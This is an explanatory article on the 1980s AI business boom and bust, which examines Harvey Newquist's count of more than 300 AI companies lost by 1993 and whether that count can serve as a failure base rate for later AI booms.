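# Harvey Newquist's count of AI companies lost after the 1980s boom

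## The 1980s AI boom and how it ended

By the end of 1993, more than 300 artificial intelligence companies had shut down, gone bankrupt or been acquired. Writers credit that figure to *The Brain Makers* (1994), a history of the AI business by the industry analyst Harvey Newquist, and still quote it as a measure of how badly an AI boom can end.

Used that way, the figure stands in for a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. Forecasters use a base rate as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and here it is the AI companies of the 1980s. Whether they are a good reference class for later companies depends a great deal on what they sold and why people stopped buying it.

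People in the field call the slump after the boom an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI. The phrase predates the slump and comes from a panel at a 1984 AI conference, where researchers who remembered the lean 1970s warned businesses that enthusiasm for AI had gone too far.

### What the boom was selling

The boom's main product was the expert system, a program that answers questions in a narrow field by applying rules taken from human experts. The showpiece was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building in December 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation.

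Digital let customers pick their own parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind, and somebody had to check for every order whether the parts would fit together. The company's attempts to automate this job with ordinary software had all failed, McDermott recounted in *The Formative Years* (1981). He thought they failed because the job required so much particular knowledge.

R1 took in a customer's order, added any necessary parts the customer had forgotten, and produced diagrams that showed a technician where each component went. The program kept its information in three places, which McDermott described in *R1* (1980). A database listed about eight properties for each of the 420 components that Digital supported for its VAX-11/780 computer. A working memory held the order and the half-finished configuration. A third store held 772 rules, each of the form "if these conditions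 hold, do this". Under one rule, roughly, if a dual-port disk drive had no place yet and two controllers of the right type had nothing attached to them, R1 assigned the drive to both. At each step, the program found a rule whose conditions matched the working memory and carried out its action, which changed the memory for the next step. An average order had 90 components and took about 1,050 steps, or two and a half minutes of computing time.

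McDermott slowly gathered the rules from people who knew the work. He learned the basics from a Digital engineer and two manuals, wrote about 250 rules and had a prototype that could handle simple orders. He showed its output to experts, asked them what was wrong and wrote more rules. By September 1979 there were about 750, and McDermott remarked that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts checked R1's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980.

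The program's savings are less clear than the literature suggests. The usual figure is $40 million, but some sources give it as a yearly saving, including the blog post *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, and others as a total over six years. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* is a better source, a magazine report from when Digital was still running almost every order through the program. It put the saving at $25 million a year. At that rate, the program would have saved $150 million in six years, so a six-year total of $40 million could be right only if the savings began small and grew steeply. A saving of $40 million a year would have to refer to a different year or a wider set of programs. The best figure is $25 million a year, and the best starting point for more precision is *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of the company's own team.

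### The companies

R1 was one manufacturer's project, built with a university. The boom came when other people set out to sell similar systems. They did so as AI vendors, which are companies that sell AI software, hardware or services.

Some vendors made Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Lisp ran poorly on the ordinary computers of the time. The leading maker of Lisp machines was Symbolics. According to *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* (1994), Hans Moravec's review of Newquist's book, its buyers were research groups, other AI companies and those companies' immediate clients. Because Symbolics relied on this narrow group, any drop in demand for expert systems would soon hurt its customers and then its own sales. Other firms, including Lucid and Franz, sold versions of Lisp as software for general-purpose computers.

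A larger group sold tools for building expert systems. These were usually "shells", expert systems with the rules removed so that customers could add their own. Many shells descended from EMYCIN, or "Empty MYCIN", which Stanford researchers made by removing the medical knowledge from the diagnosis program MYCIN. The two best-known tool vendors, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both formed around the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Roland (2002) describes how they began in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the Pentagon's AI programme of those years.

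IntelliCorp started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to a program for planning gene-cloning experiments. Sales were weak. On Feigenbaum's suggestion, the company turned EMYCIN into a general shell called KEE, released it in late 1983 as its money was running out, and changed its name to sound more like a computer firm. Teknowledge began when Feigenbaum invited nineteen other computer scientists to invest a few thousand dollars each. Almost none of them had run a business. At first, the company earned most of its money from consulting, such as a two-day seminar on expert systems for the army. This was common in the early 1980s, when many firms built custom systems for one client at a time. Consulting was unlikely to be very profitable, so Teknowledge moved into products, including a $12,000 shell for the IBM personal computer.

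The AI industry had no clear boundaries. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former stock analyst who followed these vendors through the decade also counts programs that let people question a database in plain English as a line of AI business. He admits he earned fees by steering investors into money-losing companies in all the main lines, including Symbolics and Teknowledge. He also recalls that Machine Intelligence, a machine-vision company, spun off a small database firm, Symantec, which later became a very large software company and is not usually thought of as an AI vendor.

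Public money helped to start and sustain the boom. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years. The programme also attracted venture capital, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing. The contracts were substantial for young companies. Roland records about $1.3 million for IntelliCorp in 1984, a further $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989, and a two-year budget of $1.8 million for Teknowledge. DARPA was asking for a general-purpose expert-system tool far beyond anything on the market, and Roland judged that these two start-ups had submitted the best proposals.

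### How the market came apart

The decline began with hardware. Lisp machines cost around $50,000 and were worth buying only while no cheaper computer ran Lisp as well. In the second half of the 1980s, engineering workstations caught up, especially those from Sun Microsystems, and according to the National Research Council, they undermined the Lisp machine makers. Lisp software companies contributed by selling versions of the language for the workstations. Personal computers caught up a few years later.

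Vendors and customers then began to write expert systems in C instead of Lisp. Most commercial programmers already knew C, so a company that wanted an expert system no longer had to hire Lisp specialists or buy them special computers. Bill Park, a robotics and expert-systems engineer who had been out of work for 14 months, wrote in the online discussion *AI Winter Refugees* (1992) that any C programmer fresh out of school would now do. Park was joking for much of his post, but he was also passing on what people had been saying at that summer's main American AI conference. The first popular explanation he listed was that too many vendors had been chasing too few customers.

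Cheap machines and a familiar language let customers do without vendors altogether. Moravec says the bubble deflated partly because clients found they could build their applications in-house for less. Some had been doing so all along. According to Software Memories, a man from United Airlines said at a small conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system the airline had built itself was bringing in over $100 million a year. No AI vendor earned anything from that system. The analyst assumed the man had misspoken, though others in the room took him seriously.

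Maintenance was a different sort of problem, because the fault lay in the technology. A rule base is correct only for the products and practices it describes, and those change. R1 had grown to about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary account, and Digital had to keep a permanent team to maintain it. Digital could afford that, but smaller users often could not. Park gives the comic example of a factory whose expert system diagnoses faults in an electric pretzel-bending machine. When the factory buys a gas-fired model, the system keeps recommending new fuses. The National Research Council, borrowing a word from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, calls such programs "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete or too narrow to use.

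The loss of defence money came last, although histories of the period often place it nearer the start. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought little of expert systems and cut AI hard. Yet total federal spending on AI research kept rising, from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, according to yearly figures that the Council reproduces. DARPA's basic research in AI fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, but its applied spending rose by more than that. Chuck Williams of Inference, another tool vendor, dated the start of the AI winter to the first quarter of 1987. The cuts are very unlikely to have started the slump, since it was under way before they showed in the totals. More probably, they took away money that companies already losing customers could have fallen back on.

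So a good part of the collapse happened because buyers kept using the technique but stopped buying from the supplier. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use. It also names vendors that did well, including Gensym, founded in 1986, and Trilogy, which sold software for much the same job as R1, a system one of its founders had studied. Even at the low point, people in the field disagreed about how bad things were. In the same 1992 discussion, Roberto Desimone of the research institute SRI International wrote that he saw no widespread reduction in AI staff, though he acknowledged that his contacts on the applied side might have given him a biased view.

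### Newquist and his book

Newquist watched all of this as a business writer. He founded and published *AI Trends*, a newsletter on the industry, and wrote columns for the trade magazines *Computerworld*, *AI Expert* and *Expert Systems Journal*. On his web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, he claims to have written more about AI than anyone else on the planet. That claim is promotional, but probably few people were better placed to notice when an AI company disappeared. The historian Roland cites him on IntelliCorp's early finances.

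*The Brain Makers* grew out of that reporting. It covers the period from the mechanical men of antiquity to the early 1990s, and its promotional page advertises an inside look at "the origins, intrigue, and politics of the companies in the industry".

Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, reviewed Newquist's book in 1994. He found it "pretty interesting" within what he called its one-sided scope, but described its technical explanations as "ranging from poor to inane". He also disliked its tone, complaining that Newquist sneered at academics and fawned over executives with business degrees. The weak technical explanations matter little for the count of lost companies, since Newquist's expertise was in companies and their finances.

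Newquist's omissions matter more. Moravec points out that the book omits companies that made products for technical users, such as the maker of the mathematics program Mathematica, and an earlier boom in small assembly robots and industrial vision systems. The pioneers of that boom failed just as robots were becoming essential to manufacturing. If Newquist's count has the same gaps, it would lean towards the Lisp and expert-system firms he covered most closely. Moravec's review is also weaker corroboration than it looks, because he probably took some of his company history from the book he was reviewing. The National Research Council's account of the Lisp machine makers is a better check, and it matches both of theirs on the workstations.

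## Where the figure comes from and what it counts

Most people probably come across the figure in an online encyclopedia article on the history of AI. The article says that 300 or more companies had "shut down, gone bankrupt, or been acquired", and that these losses more or less ended AI's first commercial wave. It cites page 440 of Newquist's book. The wording is the encyclopedia editors' own and has no quotation marks in the article, but the next sentence quotes Newquist, from the same page, on how far commercial AI now depended on neural networks. Whoever wrote the passage seems to have consulted that page, so the number is very likely there. It is less certain that Newquist himself counted closures, bankruptcies and acquisitions together, or thought that they had ended the commercial wave.

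A few paragraphs earlier, the same article refers to "dozens" of companies failing, citing pages 501 and 511 of the same book. "Dozens" suggests a much smaller number than 300, so the two descriptions need some reconciling.

### Two editions behind one reference

Google Books lists the 1994 Sams Publishing edition of *The Brain Makers* at 488 pages, so that edition has no page 501. The encyclopedia's only entry for the book gives the date, publisher and library catalogue number that libraries record for the first edition, but its ISBN differs from the one Google Books gives for that edition and presumably belongs to a reissue. Relayer Group reissued the book as an e-book in February 2021, with a longer title and a description that extends to 2015.

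Page 440 almost certainly refers to the 1994 edition. The best evidence is in the footnotes of *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s that cites the Sams edition throughout. The thesis cites pages 421 to 423 and 435 on IntelliCorp's troubles in 1991 and 1992, and page 442 on how the tool vendor Neuron Data came through the slump. A count of companies lost by the end of 1993 would fit naturally between those passages.

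The reissue's page numbers seem to run higher. The encyclopedia places Newquist's account of the Turing test at pages 92 to 98, while Phillips places the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which ought to come later, somewhere in pages 45 to 75. If the gap persists, the reissue's closing chapters would fall around page 500, where the reference for "dozens" points, so both numbers may well come from the same part of the book. A reader could check the claim at page 440 of the 1994 edition or at about page 500 of a reissue.

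The two numbers also count different outcomes. The 300 are exits, meaning companies that stopped being independent businesses because they closed, went bankrupt or were acquired, while the "dozens" are failures, meaning only those that closed or went bankrupt. "Dozens" is too vague to show what share of the 300 were acquired. Taken literally, it would mean that most were, and the end of the boom would look more like consolidation than collapse. Restating the claim as "300 AI companies failed" therefore changes its meaning, possibly by a lot.

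### How Newquist might have counted

The method behind the figure is undocumented. Neither the encyclopedia article nor Newquist's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, provides a list of companies, a directory or a counting rule. Phillips thanks Newquist for his help and drew on the book for data, but her table of what became of the companies covers 13 firms.

Newquist may have worked from the files of his newsletter, *AI Trends*, since a newsletter publisher would have had reasons to track which companies were still in business. This is a guess, and he could as easily have made a round estimate from memory.

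The cut-off was probably just when Newquist finished writing. Nagle (1994) announced in an online post of 16 April 1994, *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, that the book was "just out". A printed book normally takes months to produce, so Newquist can have had little time after December 1993 to check which companies had survived the year. The slump continued after that date, and several well-known companies failed in the following twelve months.

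### The choices behind any such count

Whatever his method, Newquist had to decide which firms counted as AI companies. He would have had trouble reaching 300 with a narrow definition. Phillips writes that there were ultimately "dozens" of expert-system companies, and only a handful of firms made Lisp machines. Her estimate is not independent of Newquist's book, but it suggests that he also counted other kinds of firms, perhaps consultancies, machine-vision firms and neural-network start-ups. If so, the typical company among the 300 was probably smaller and more obscure than Symbolics or Teknowledge.

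Some companies are hard to classify under any definition. Thinking Machines and Kendall Square Research built supercomputers that customers used partly for AI, but Phillips leaves both out because they were not directly part of the boom in Lisp and expert systems. People in the industry also told her that they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. A company that prospered by dropping the label could therefore disappear from a list of AI companies, and a careless counter might record it as lost.

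The total also depends on which countries the count covers. Britain and Japan both had large government AI programmes in the 1980s. A count limited to American companies would leave out ExperTech, an English company that came close to merging with Gold Hill, a Massachusetts firm that sold Lisp for personal computers. A worldwide count could record Symbolics as one exit or two, because its British subsidiary went through its own liquidation in England.

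A count of lost companies also leaves out divisions that larger firms closed. In 1986, according to Phillips, Lisp Machines Inc. had 13% of the market for Lisp machines and the electronics company Texas Instruments had 12%. Lisp Machines went bankrupt the next year and adds one to any count. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991, which took a supplier of almost the same size out of the market, but no company disappeared. The distinction can be arbitrary. Xerox turned its AI unit into a separate company, Envos, in 1988 and shut it down in 1989. If Xerox had closed the unit before making it a separate company, the closure would not have added to the count.

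Mergers raise a different difficulty because they combine several companies into one. Artificial Intelligence Corporation, or AICorp, sold software that let people query a database in English. It bought a small expert-system vendor, 1st Class Expert Systems, in 1990, and merged with a competitor, Aion, in 1992 to form Trinzic. This could be counted as two losses, because three companies became one, or as three, because all three original names disappeared.

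The count also depends on when the period starts. Moravec's review, *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, places the boom in small robots and vision systems about five years before the AI boom. An early start date would include the companies lost from that earlier boom, if they count as AI companies.

### Eight companies at the end of 1993

To illustrate the effect of these choices, the table classifies eight well-known vendors by their position on 31 December 1993. They are a convenient set for testing rules, but they don't provide an industry-wide rate.

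| Company | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Bankrupt | Filed in January 1993 but was still trading |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Bankrupt | Filed in April 1987; another company bought its assets |
| Lucid | Surviving | Collapsed in 1994 |
| Teknowledge | Acquired | Merged with American Cimflex around the end of 1988 |
| IntelliCorp | Shrunken | Still independent after a failed sale |
| Gold Hill | Shrunken | Employees bought it after heavy layoffs |
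| Aion | Acquired | Merged with AICorp in 1992 |
| Inference | Surviving | Remained independent until 2000 |

Several of these codes are debatable. Symbolics, for example, had gone bankrupt but had not shut down. It had filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it tries to reach terms with its creditors. Phillips describes Symbolics in one chapter as a company that "still survives", but her table of outcomes lists it as bankrupt, with its assets held by a successor.

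Phillips found that Lucid never filed under Chapter 11, though histories usually say it went bankrupt in 1994. It had told its creditors that it would file. It sold its products in pieces, and most creditors got about twenty cents on the dollar. There was no Chapter 11 filing, so a search of court records for bankrupt AI companies would miss it.

Teknowledge is harder to classify. One could code it as acquired in 1988 or as a survivor that spent about five years under a different name. Its merger produced Cimflex-Teknowledge, which kept losing money. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of Teknowledge's founders, took charge of the merged company and restored the old name, and by the end of 1994 it was profitable. Moravec wrote that Teknowledge had shrunk to "a small division", which may describe the years after the merger but is hard to reconcile with what Phillips reports.

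IntelliCorp nearly ended up in the "acquired" column. In August 1991 it agreed to sell itself to KnowledgeWare, a software company, for $34 million. In November KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected quarterly loss and the deal fell through. IntelliCorp stayed independent, but it had not had a profitable year since 1989 and had already begun to turn away from its main product, KEE.

Gold Hill employed 85 people at its height. It was down to 21 in March 1990, when it laid off 11 of them, and the three founders left. Some of the remaining employees then bought the company and returned it to profit.

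The total now depends on the counting rule. The strictest rule gives one, because only Lisp Machines had stopped trading altogether. Counting failures gives two, Lisp Machines and Symbolics. Counting exits gives four if both mergers count as acquisitions, and five if the employees' purchase of Gold Hill does too. Any total from two to five fits the encyclopedia's wording. Moving the cut-off back to the end of 1994 adds Lucid, for a total of six.

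A looser definition of collapse would add IntelliCorp, bringing the total to seven out of eight. Writers at the time used this looser definition. Nagle listed four "debacles" from Newquist's book: Symbolics, Lisp Machines, Gold Hill and IntelliCorp. Three of the four were still in business. Moravec's review likewise describes IntelliCorp and Gold Hill as evaporating with the 1980s. If Newquist used the same definition, his total would include companies that never exited.

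### What an acquisition can mean

Acquisitions are the figure's weakest evidence of failure, because companies get bought for very different reasons. AICorp's purchase of 1st Class Expert Systems looks like a good outcome for the smaller firm. AICorp wanted a product for cheap personal computers to go with the one it sold for mainframes, and within months AICorp went public at a valuation of $80 million. IntelliCorp's sale, which fell through, would have been closer to breaking even, since the $34 million price was slightly more than the $31.7 million the company had raised in its two share offerings.

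The sale of Lisp Machines was partly a rescue. Tech Monitor reported that Gigamos, a Canadian company, won the assets with a bid of $3.25 million, ahead of the computer maker Data General and Symbolics, and that most of the staff would be offered jobs. In a draft letter to customers, Gigamos said it was open for business and would supply and service the machines they had bought. Investors, who had put in about $40 million, still lost heavily. Phillips records that Gigamos later failed because of an unrelated lawsuit, so a careless tally could count the same business twice.

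Symbolics is the clearest case of a company whose remains were sold. Symbolics (1996) gives the details in filings with the US securities regulator. The company entered Chapter 11 on 27 January 1993, spent more than two years looking for new capital, and negotiated with at least fifteen parties over a sale of all or part of the business. In July 1995 the court approved the sale of substantially all its assets to Princeton Capital Finance Company for about $535,000 after adjustments. That was less than one per cent of the venture capital invested in Symbolics, which Phillips puts at more than $70 million.

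Legal and accounting bills in the Symbolics bankruptcy came to about $674,000, more than the whole sale had brought in. Ordinary creditors, who had claims of about $11.7 million, stood to get nothing, as did the shareholders. A tally that recorded Symbolics only as "acquired" would put it in the same category as 1st Class. A cut-off at the end of 1993 avoids this problem because the sale had not happened yet, so Symbolics counts as a bankruptcy.

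Moravec gives a different account, in which Symbolics "became Macsyma, Inc.", a company that sold a program for symbolic mathematics. This is wrong, but the confusion is understandable. MIT had developed the program, Macsyma, and licensed it to Symbolics. The University of Delaware's *Macsyma* page records that the rights were later sold to Macsyma, Inc. *History of Macsyma*, from the project behind Maxima, a free descendant of the program, dates the purchase to 1992 and names the buyer as Richard Petti, who founded Macsyma, Inc. to carry on the program.

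Macsyma, Inc. took over one product before the bankruptcy, and Symbolics continued without it. The court dismissed the bankruptcy case in May 1996, two years after Moravec's review. Anyone who relied on Moravec would record Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, as a company that had shrunk and changed its name, and would leave it out of the count of failures.

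## Turning the count into a failure rate

Even a list with Symbolics and every other company coded correctly would give only a count. To get a failure rate, we have to divide that count by the number of companies that could have exited. Three hundred exits would be a disaster for an industry of 400 companies but a good result for one of 3,000.

### The arithmetic

The simplest measure is the exit share, which is exits divided by all the companies that were ever in the market during the period. With E for exits and N for companies, the exit share q is:

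q = E / N

Exit share tends to rise with the length of the period, so a share over eight years is not comparable with one over three. The annual exit rate, h, gets round this. If every company has the same chance h of exiting each year, a fraction 1 − h gets through one year and (1 − h)^T gets through T years. That fraction has to equal the share still in business at the end, which is 1 − q. Solving for h gives:

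h = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/T)

The table shows this calculation for 300 exits over eight years, roughly 1986 to 1993. The values of N are illustrative. The last column is also illustrative and is based on the assumption that 60% of the exits were acquisitions, which leaves 120 failures. The 60% comes from a 2026 study of 914 AI companies, but the share for the 1980s is unknown.

| Companies ever in the market (N) | Exit share (q) | Annual exit rate (h) | Failures as a share of companies |
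|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 75% | 16% | 30% |
| 600 | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 4% | 12% |

Errors in the denominator could easily change the exit share more than errors in Newquist's count would. If he missed 30 companies, the share in the middle row rises from 50% to 55%. If there were 400 companies instead of 600, it rises to 75%.

The formula for h also assumes that every company was at risk for all eight years, and many weren't. A company founded at the start of 1989 had only five years in which to exit before the cut-off. Including these late entrants makes h too low. If each of the 600 companies had entered four years before the cut-off, the same 50% exit share would mean about 16% a year instead of 8%. The proper method is to divide the number of exits by the total years all the companies were in business, but this requires a list of companies with their entry and exit dates.

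### How many companies there were

Directories and market studies of the time offer several partial counts. The most useful is in *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (Kemoff, 1986), a guide for investors and job hunters. It lists 36 companies in expert systems, 17 in natural language, 13 in voice recognition and 34 in machine vision. Texas Instruments appears in three of these lists, so they contain 98 different names. The guide also lists AI hardware makers and companies selling the AI languages Lisp and Prolog, which bring the total to about 120.

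The total of 120 omits some companies, because Kemoff's expert-system list was, by his own description, partial and he put robotics in a separate appendix. But it also includes IBM, Xerox, General Electric and other giants. A count of lost companies doesn't include closed divisions, so the denominator should exclude these giants, which leaves perhaps 100 companies.

Stone (1987), in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, counted a similar number of exhibitors, 110, at that year's main American AI conference and thought they included most of the significant US vendors. The match is partly luck, since the exhibitors probably included publishers and big computer makers, and some small vendors would have stayed away because of the cost. Still, it is reasonable to think that the visible American industry in 1986 consisted of about 100 specialist companies.

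These are snapshots, but N must also include every company that left the market before 1986 or entered it afterwards. Even if all 120 of Kemoff's companies had gone by the end of 1993, Newquist's count of 300 would include another 180. Some of those may have closed before the guide came out or been too obscure to be listed. If all 180 arrived later, about 25 companies a year must have entered the market and then disappeared.

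That is more plausible than it sounds, because a new line of business opened up after the guide appeared. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules someone wrote. Johnson reported in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* that dozens of small companies were springing up to sell them. Kemoff divided the field into seven product groups, and neural networks were not one of them. Newquist wrote about neural networks on the page that seems to contain the figure of 300, so he very likely had these companies in mind.

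Market studies are less help with the denominator because they measured money. *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), by the market research firm INPUT, has two tables of "selected" expert-system vendors, with 13 different names between them. Dividing Newquist's count by 13 would give an exit share of over 2,000%. The study's market forecast also left out robotics, vision, speech recognition and most specialised hardware.

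The study helps explain why so many companies entered. INPUT estimated sales of AI applications at $65 million in 1984 and expected $885 million by 1990, which would have supported many vendors. The study also gives an idea of how small the companies were. Artificial Intelligence Corporation, which INPUT thought had 40% of the natural-language market, had revenue of about $4 million. A competitor, Cognitive Systems, had 23 employees and revenue of about $1 million. INPUT described making a profit as the most immediate problem for expert-system start-ups, most of which relied on development contracts or venture capital.

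Phillips traced the later histories of 13 companies, the only group with a known total. By 1999 three had gone bankrupt, three had become part of other companies and seven were still operating. So 46% had exited, over a period much longer than eight years. However, she picked well-known companies with instructive histories, and well-known companies probably had more money to survive on than most. Acquisitions made up half of the six exits, or a third if Lucid's piecemeal sale counts as a failure. Six exits are too few to establish the share of acquisitions, but they are a reason to doubt that it was as high as 60%.

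### A growing market that lost money

The expert-system market was growing during at least part of the period in which 300 companies were lost. The evidence comes from a trade newsletter, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990). Its editor, Paul Harmon, surveyed vendors and customers every year, using what he admitted was a "less than scientific methodology".

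Harmon reported that several vendors of expert-system tools had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, and that many sellers of cheap tools for personal computers had disappeared. But he estimated that US sales of mid-priced tools rose from $23.5 million in 1988 to about $30 million in 1989, and sales of mainframe tools from $11 million to about $22 million. New vendors were still arriving in 1989, though he thought it was probably too late for a small company to launch another general-purpose tool.

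His explanation was that customers had begun to standardise. A large company would choose a tool that ran on its mainframe and then buy the personal-computer version from the same vendor, so specialists in personal-computer tools lost sales even as the use of expert systems spread. In a shakeout like this, the market settles on a few suppliers, so exits probably came in bursts that a constant annual rate would not show.

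Harmon's forecasts show the risk of judging survival from inside the industry. He wrote "Clearly, Lucid is going to survive" four years before the company collapsed. He also named Aion the big winner of 1989, three years before it merged with AICorp.

The fullest account of the industry's finances is the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which the US Commerce Department prepared because Congress wanted to know the state of technologies important to defence. It was released in August 1994 and draws on surveys of companies and universities (Charles, 1995, *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*). The assessment's figures run to 1993, so it covers almost the same period as Newquist's count.

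The department estimated the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1993, of which North America accounted for roughly $600 million. AI vendors collected slightly over $200 million of that North American total in sales and licence fees, and much of the rest was the value of systems that companies and government agencies built for themselves. Corporations developed an estimated $171 million worth of expert systems internally, compared with $150 million in vendor revenue from expert systems.

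Vendor revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, growing by about 15% a year or more, but it was still far below what INPUT had led people to expect. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, partly because INPUT included a lot of custom work for the military. Even so, a company that entered the business expecting an $885 million market by 1990 would have been badly disappointed.

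The vendors that answered the department's survey lost about $11 million between 1989 and 1992, or 5% of their revenue of more than $224 million. They made a profit in only one of the four years. The department blamed much of the loss on the collapse of the mainframe business, which Harmon had seen triumph in 1989. It also examined the financial statements of four large, publicly traded vendors that were not in the survey. Between 1988 and 1993, those four lost $106 million, or 22% of their $473 million in revenue.

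The survey probably makes the industry look healthier than it was, since companies that had already closed could not fill in a questionnaire. The four listed vendors are also atypical, because they were much larger than most and had raised money on the stock market that could cover losses. The figure for all vendors, including those that closed, could well lie between the two.

The assessment reports that vendors "came and went by the dozens" but doesn't give a figure for how many opened or closed. Starting an AI business was cheap, so new vendors kept arriving as others closed, and the department thought the market might be overpopulated. Only five or six leaders had emerged, and only one of them had sales above $40 million in 1993. The summary doesn't give the total number of vendors either, and it concludes that official statistics on AI were inadequate for making policy.

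The revenue figures allow a rough estimate of the denominator N, the number of companies that exited plus the number that survived. If the leaders took half of the $200 million, the other $100 million would support 100 companies the size of Cognitive Systems, or 200 companies half that size. Adding the 300 exits gives an N of about 400 to 500 and an exit share of 60% to 75%.

This is guesswork, and it probably makes N too small. The revenue figures cover North America, and most of the money came from expert systems. If Newquist counted foreign companies or makers of vision systems and robots, their surviving competitors belong in the denominator too. Companies that prospered after they stopped calling their products AI also belong there. A range of 400 to 600 seems more likely than 1,000, but nothing in the record rules out the higher figure.

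### How many would have gone anyway

Many new businesses close whether or not there is a bust. As a rule of thumb, about half of new US businesses close within five years, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data for businesses opened since 1994. By the formula above, that is 13% a year. Only the 400-company row of the table has a higher annual exit rate, at 16%, and that rate includes acquisitions. The official data do not normally count a shop or factory that keeps running under a new owner as a closure, so it is fairer to compare failures alone. If 60% of exits were acquisitions, the AI companies' annual failure rate was below the 13% for ordinary new businesses in all three rows.

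That comparison favors them, because the official data include restaurants, shops and one-person firms with almost no capital. The dot-com boom is a closer match for the AI vendors that had professional investors. Datamation reported that VentureOne, a firm that tracked venture capital, had studied all the companies that received their first venture funding in the previous ten years. The earliest were funded in 1992, so the study dates from about 2002.

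Of the 1,842 companies first funded in 1999, 22% had already gone out of business. That is about 405 companies lost in about three years from a single year's dot-com start-ups, more than Newquist counted for the whole AI boom. The share was 18% for companies first funded in 2000 and averaged 15% for those first funded between 1992 and 1998.

Allowing for time widens the gap between 22% and 15%. The 1999 companies had been funded businesses for about three years, which implies that 8% failed each year. The earlier companies had averaged about seven years, which implies a little over 2%. The bust therefore more than tripled the annual failure rate. These rates exclude acquisitions and stock market listings, which VentureOne counted separately. Another 18% of the 1999 companies had been acquired or listed, so their exit share, counting both failures and acquisitions, was between 22% and 40%.

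The 15% figure can serve as a rough estimate of the share of venture-backed companies that fail over seven or eight years in more normal times. The table applies this rate to the 1980s to show how much of the loss would have been ordinary if 120 of the 300 exits were failures, and if all 300 were.

| Companies ever in the market (N) | Failures expected without a bust | Share of 120 failures | Share of 300 failures |
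|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 50% | 20% |
| 600 | 90 | 75% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 150 | All | 50% |

The share of exits that were acquisitions matters as much as the total number of companies. If there were 500 companies, which is a middling guess, 75 would have been expected to fail without a bust. If between a third and 60% of the exits were acquisitions, there were between 120 and 200 failures, and about 40% to 60% of them would have happened anyway.

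The 15% benchmark may be too high for normal times, because VentureOne took its count after the dot-com crash, which had probably put some of the earlier companies out of business as well. But it may be too low for the typical AI vendor, because venture capitalists choose companies they expect to grow and give them money that helps them survive. Many of the companies behind Newquist's figure were probably small consultancies and software houses without such funding. The Bureau's rule of thumb is the better guide for those companies, and using it would raise the share of the losses that counts as ordinary.

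## Using the count to judge a later AI boom

Even a carefully calculated failure rate for the 1980s describes only that boom. Anyone who uses it to forecast a later one has to argue that the two booms are alike in the ways that affect whether companies survive.

### How writers use the figure

The blog post *Bust* (2024) does not make that argument. It describes the defence cuts and the missed goals of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, then reports that over 300 companies had gone by the end of 1993, "effectively ending the first commercial wave of AI". That sentence is very close to the one in the online encyclopedia and probably came from there. Neither text gives the number of companies at the start. Both use the figure to illustrate a bad slump, which is reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake it for a base rate.

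Some of the people who have studied the period most closely do not use the count. Muehlhauser (2016) looked for lessons in past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and drew on Newquist's book. He cites page 69 for the early researchers' belief that they would soon find out how humans think. He also lists Newquist among the writers who thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticisms of AI were largely right. He does not use the figure of 300 companies in his findings, and he notes that he did not set out to study how funding rose and fell.

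He concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable expert systems for narrow jobs. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The bust is weak evidence about whether people are too optimistic about human-level AI, because few of the companies that disappeared could have been selling it.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-system boom with the current one at length but doesn't use Newquist's count either. He traces four leading vendors to their ends: Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference in 1999, Teknowledge between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp in 2019. All four were still in business in some form at Newquist's cut-off.

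### Four different predictions

Someone who cites the 300 companies as a warning might mean that many AI companies will disappear, that investors will lose money, that research funding will fall, or that technical progress will slow. The count is direct evidence only about the first of these.

Investors' losses depend on how much money they put in and how much they got back. A company can close after spending very little, or stay in business for decades and still lose its shareholders most of their money. In *What history can teach us about AI frenzy*, Krugman (2025) makes the related point that a technology can transform the economy without earning profits for the businesses at its cutting edge.

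The economist Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, expects the data-centre boom to end expensively. In a working paper on the same theme, Storm argues that revenue will not grow fast enough to repay the $5 trillion of investment planned for 2026 to 2030, that AI firms will have to borrow heavily, and that their chips could be economically obsolete within two or three years. This is the sort of evidence needed to support a claim about investor losses, whether or not the forecast is right.

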